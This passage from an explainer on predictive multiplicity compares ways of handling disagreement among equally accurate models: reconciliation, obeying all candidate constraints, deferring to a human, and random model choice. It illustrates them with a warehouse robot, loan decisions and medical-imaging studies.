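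- **Outlier correction** looks for records whose labels strongly contradict the good models' average prediction. It flips such labels in the training data and can then retrain the models. In the validation data, which analysts hold back for checking models, it replaces the label with the average prediction.
- **Local patching** takes each new case and finds similar validation cases. If a model's errors on them mostly go in one direction, the method shifts its prediction to compensate, unless this would make the model less accurate on the similar cases.
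- **Pairwise reconciliation** starts with the two models that disagree most. It takes the larger group from step 2 of Reconcile and finds which model is less accurate there. It then moves that model's predictions towards a weighted mixture of the real outcomes and the original average of all the models. If this improves accuracy enough, it makes the same shift for new cases where the pair disagrees in the same direction.

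The researchers applied these methods to the 25 best models for each of four datasets. Two of the datasets come from a US census survey, one on whether people have moved house and the other on whether they have a long commute. In the table, disagreement is how often two models' probabilities differ by more than five points. Changes in disagreement are relative to the original 25 models, and changes in accuracy are relative to averaging those models.

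| Dataset | Disagreement, pairwise only | Accuracy, pairwise only | Disagreement, all three | Accuracy, all three | Accuracy, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −99.7% | +0.28% | −98.8% | +0.25% | +0.37% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.73% | −99.0% | −0.74% | +0.43% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +0.99% | −87.7% | +0.91% | −0.06% |
| Commuting | −96.1% | +2.58% | −95.6% | +2.42% | +2.61% |

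Pairwise reconciliation removes nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. On three of the four datasets, the model that did best on the validation data was slightly more accurate than any reconciled version. Local patching on its own reduced disagreement by only 19% to 40% and lowered accuracy on every dataset, perhaps because it used only five similar cases.

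Haghighat and colleagues see the clearest benefit of combining methods in a measure of how closely predictions match the outcomes of 30 similar cases. But a plain majority vote beat all their methods on this measure in all four datasets. The measure gives better scores to overconfident predictions. If 60% of similar cases have a positive outcome, a prediction of 60% has an average error of 0.48, while a prediction of 100% has an average error of 0.40.

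Outlier correction is also risky when the goal is to recover a constraint, because a demonstration that contradicts most good models may be a mistake or the only record of a rare exception.

### Why reconciliation doesn't help in the warehouse

Reconciliation needs outcomes from cases where the models disagree. "Wet" and "person" agree on all four demonstrations, so Reconcile stops at step 1 and leaves both rules unchanged. Roth and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the distribution the sample came from. In a wider population, the models can still disagree often if the sample rarely or never includes the cases where they differ.

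Local patching does no better. The robot entered a dry, empty aisle and avoided a wet, occupied one. A wet, empty aisle differs from each in one respect, so the most similar cases support opposite predictions.

Suppose somebody now sees the robot enter a wet, empty aisle and stay out of a dry, occupied one. Reconcile would correct "wet" twice, turning it into "person". But if those were the only two candidates, either observation alone would have ruled out "wet". Reconciliation adds little to simple elimination when the robot always obeys its constraint. It is more useful for predicting outcomes such as reoffending, where the data are noisy and no available model is exactly right.

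### Obeying every candidate at once

A cautious robot can stay out of an aisle if any candidate forbids it. With the four candidates, it enters only dry, empty aisles, so it stays out in six of the eight situations, compared with four under "wet" alone. But it cannot break the intended constraint if that constraint is one of the four. It also obeys all 16 perfect functions, and even a constraint that switches between "wet" and "person" depending on an unrecorded load. It could still break a constraint that sometimes closes dry, empty aisles.

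The time lost by avoiding disputed aisles depends on how common they are and how long the detours take. Suppose a detour adds one minute, and entering a forbidden aisle does as much harm as losing h minutes. If p is the probability that the aisle is forbidden, the detour is worthwhile when p × h is greater than 1. If hitting a person is as bad as losing 100,000 minutes, even a 0.01% chance justifies the detour. If wrongly crossing a wet floor means a minute and a half of cleaning, the detour is worthwhile only when p is above two-thirds.

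With p at 50% in both kinds of disputed aisle, the robot should avoid the dry, occupied ones and cross the wet, empty ones. Following "person" would lead to the same behavior, although the demonstrations support "person" no more than "wet". Because the difference in harm determines the choice, a manager can defend it without claiming to know the intended constraint.

Sometimes obeying every candidate leaves the robot no permitted way to do its task. Suppose it needs to recharge, and one route to the charger is wet and empty while the other is dry and occupied. "Wet" forbids only the first route and "person" forbids only the second, so a robot that obeys both can take neither. If waiting would let the battery run out in a dangerous place, the robot needs another option, such as calling for help or crossing the wet floor slowly.

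A large tolerance has the same effect. At a tolerance of 0.25, the Rashomon set holds 80 functions, and for each of the eight situations, at least one function forbids it. A robot that obeyed all 80 would never enter an aisle, even one it has safely entered before. Obeying every candidate therefore works only if the list of candidates is carefully chosen.

In many decisions about people, neither answer is clearly the cautious one. Refusing a loan protects the lender but may harm an applicant who would have repaid. Roth and colleagues suggest giving people the most favourable prediction when the best models still disagree about them, provided there are few such people. Singh and Castillo proposed a similar approach for prison releases, which reduced false alarms but missed more people who reoffended.

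### Asking a person

The robot can also act alone where the candidates agree and ask a person where they don't. It would then handle four of the eight situations itself. Each answer may eliminate candidates, although it shows what that person wants, which may differ from what the original demonstrator was doing.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tests this approach on medical images. For each dataset and type of network, the researchers trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They grouped these into ensembles of two, five or ten, which gave an answer only when every member agreed. This usually made the answers more accurate and more consistent between ensembles.

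The amount of work left for doctors varied greatly. With one type of network, the 50 models disagreed on only 1.2% of blood-cell images. With another, they disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images, so requiring all 50 to agree would send that half to a doctor, even though each network was wrong on only about 12% of the images on average. On chest X-rays, every model in an ensemble sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and referring disagreements to a doctor cannot catch these errors.

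*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) replaces unanimity with a statistical test, and the ensemble gives no answer when the vote is too close to rule out chance. With ten models and a 5% significance level, at least nine must agree. When the ensemble answers, it is unlikely to contradict the majority of all the models the same training procedure could produce, though that majority may still be wrong.

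*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* also checks how sensitive the models are to small changes in a case. Its score is

|average prediction − 0.5| − average change in the models' predictions

If the average prediction is 0.8 and small changes to the case move the predictions by 0.1 on average, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The system refers cases with scores below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more errors but also sends more correct predictions for review. In tests on text and tabular data, ensembles let far fewer errors through than a single model and referred only moderately more cases.

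The 100 models for each test differed only in their random seeds. Referral works only if the pool contains the rival candidates. If all 100 candidates were the rule "wet", the system would never refer a dry aisle with a person in it. The study also assumes that the human reviewer is always right, which is optimistic for a hurried doctor or an engineer who has misunderstood the constraint.

### Choosing at random

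A system can pick one model at random and keep it, or pick a new one for each case. In the warehouse, both options send the robot into a dry, occupied aisle half the time on average. A robot that picks one of the four candidates and keeps it has a 50% chance of never entering such an aisle, while one that picks again at every visit has about a 0.1% chance of staying out ten times in a row. Neither option is acceptable if somebody could get hurt, since the robot could stay out of the aisle every time.

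Picking a model at random for each case gives an expected accuracy equal to the average of the models' accuracies. Haghighat and colleagues found that this method was 1% to 4% less accurate than averaging the models' predictions. It also treats identical people differently, and a rejected applicant could keep applying until a favourable model was picked.

Random choice is better justified when many organisations would otherwise use the same model. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness from the arbitrariness of using whichever model a developer happens to train, and note that deliberate randomness can prevent the same people from losing out everywhere. Suppose 30% of the good models would approve an applicant. If five lenders share one model that rejects the applicant, all five refuse. If each lender instead picks a good model independently at random, the applicant has about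 an 83% chance of at least one approval. Behzad and colleagues also consider random choice suitable for low-stakes, repeated decisions, because a person's results over time can then reflect the models' uncertainty.

Randomising among models doesn't help people whom every good model rejects, such as the qualified patients whom none of Jain and colleagues' hospital models selected. A lottery among everyone who might qualify would give them a chance of a place, but it would also give places to more people who don't qualify.
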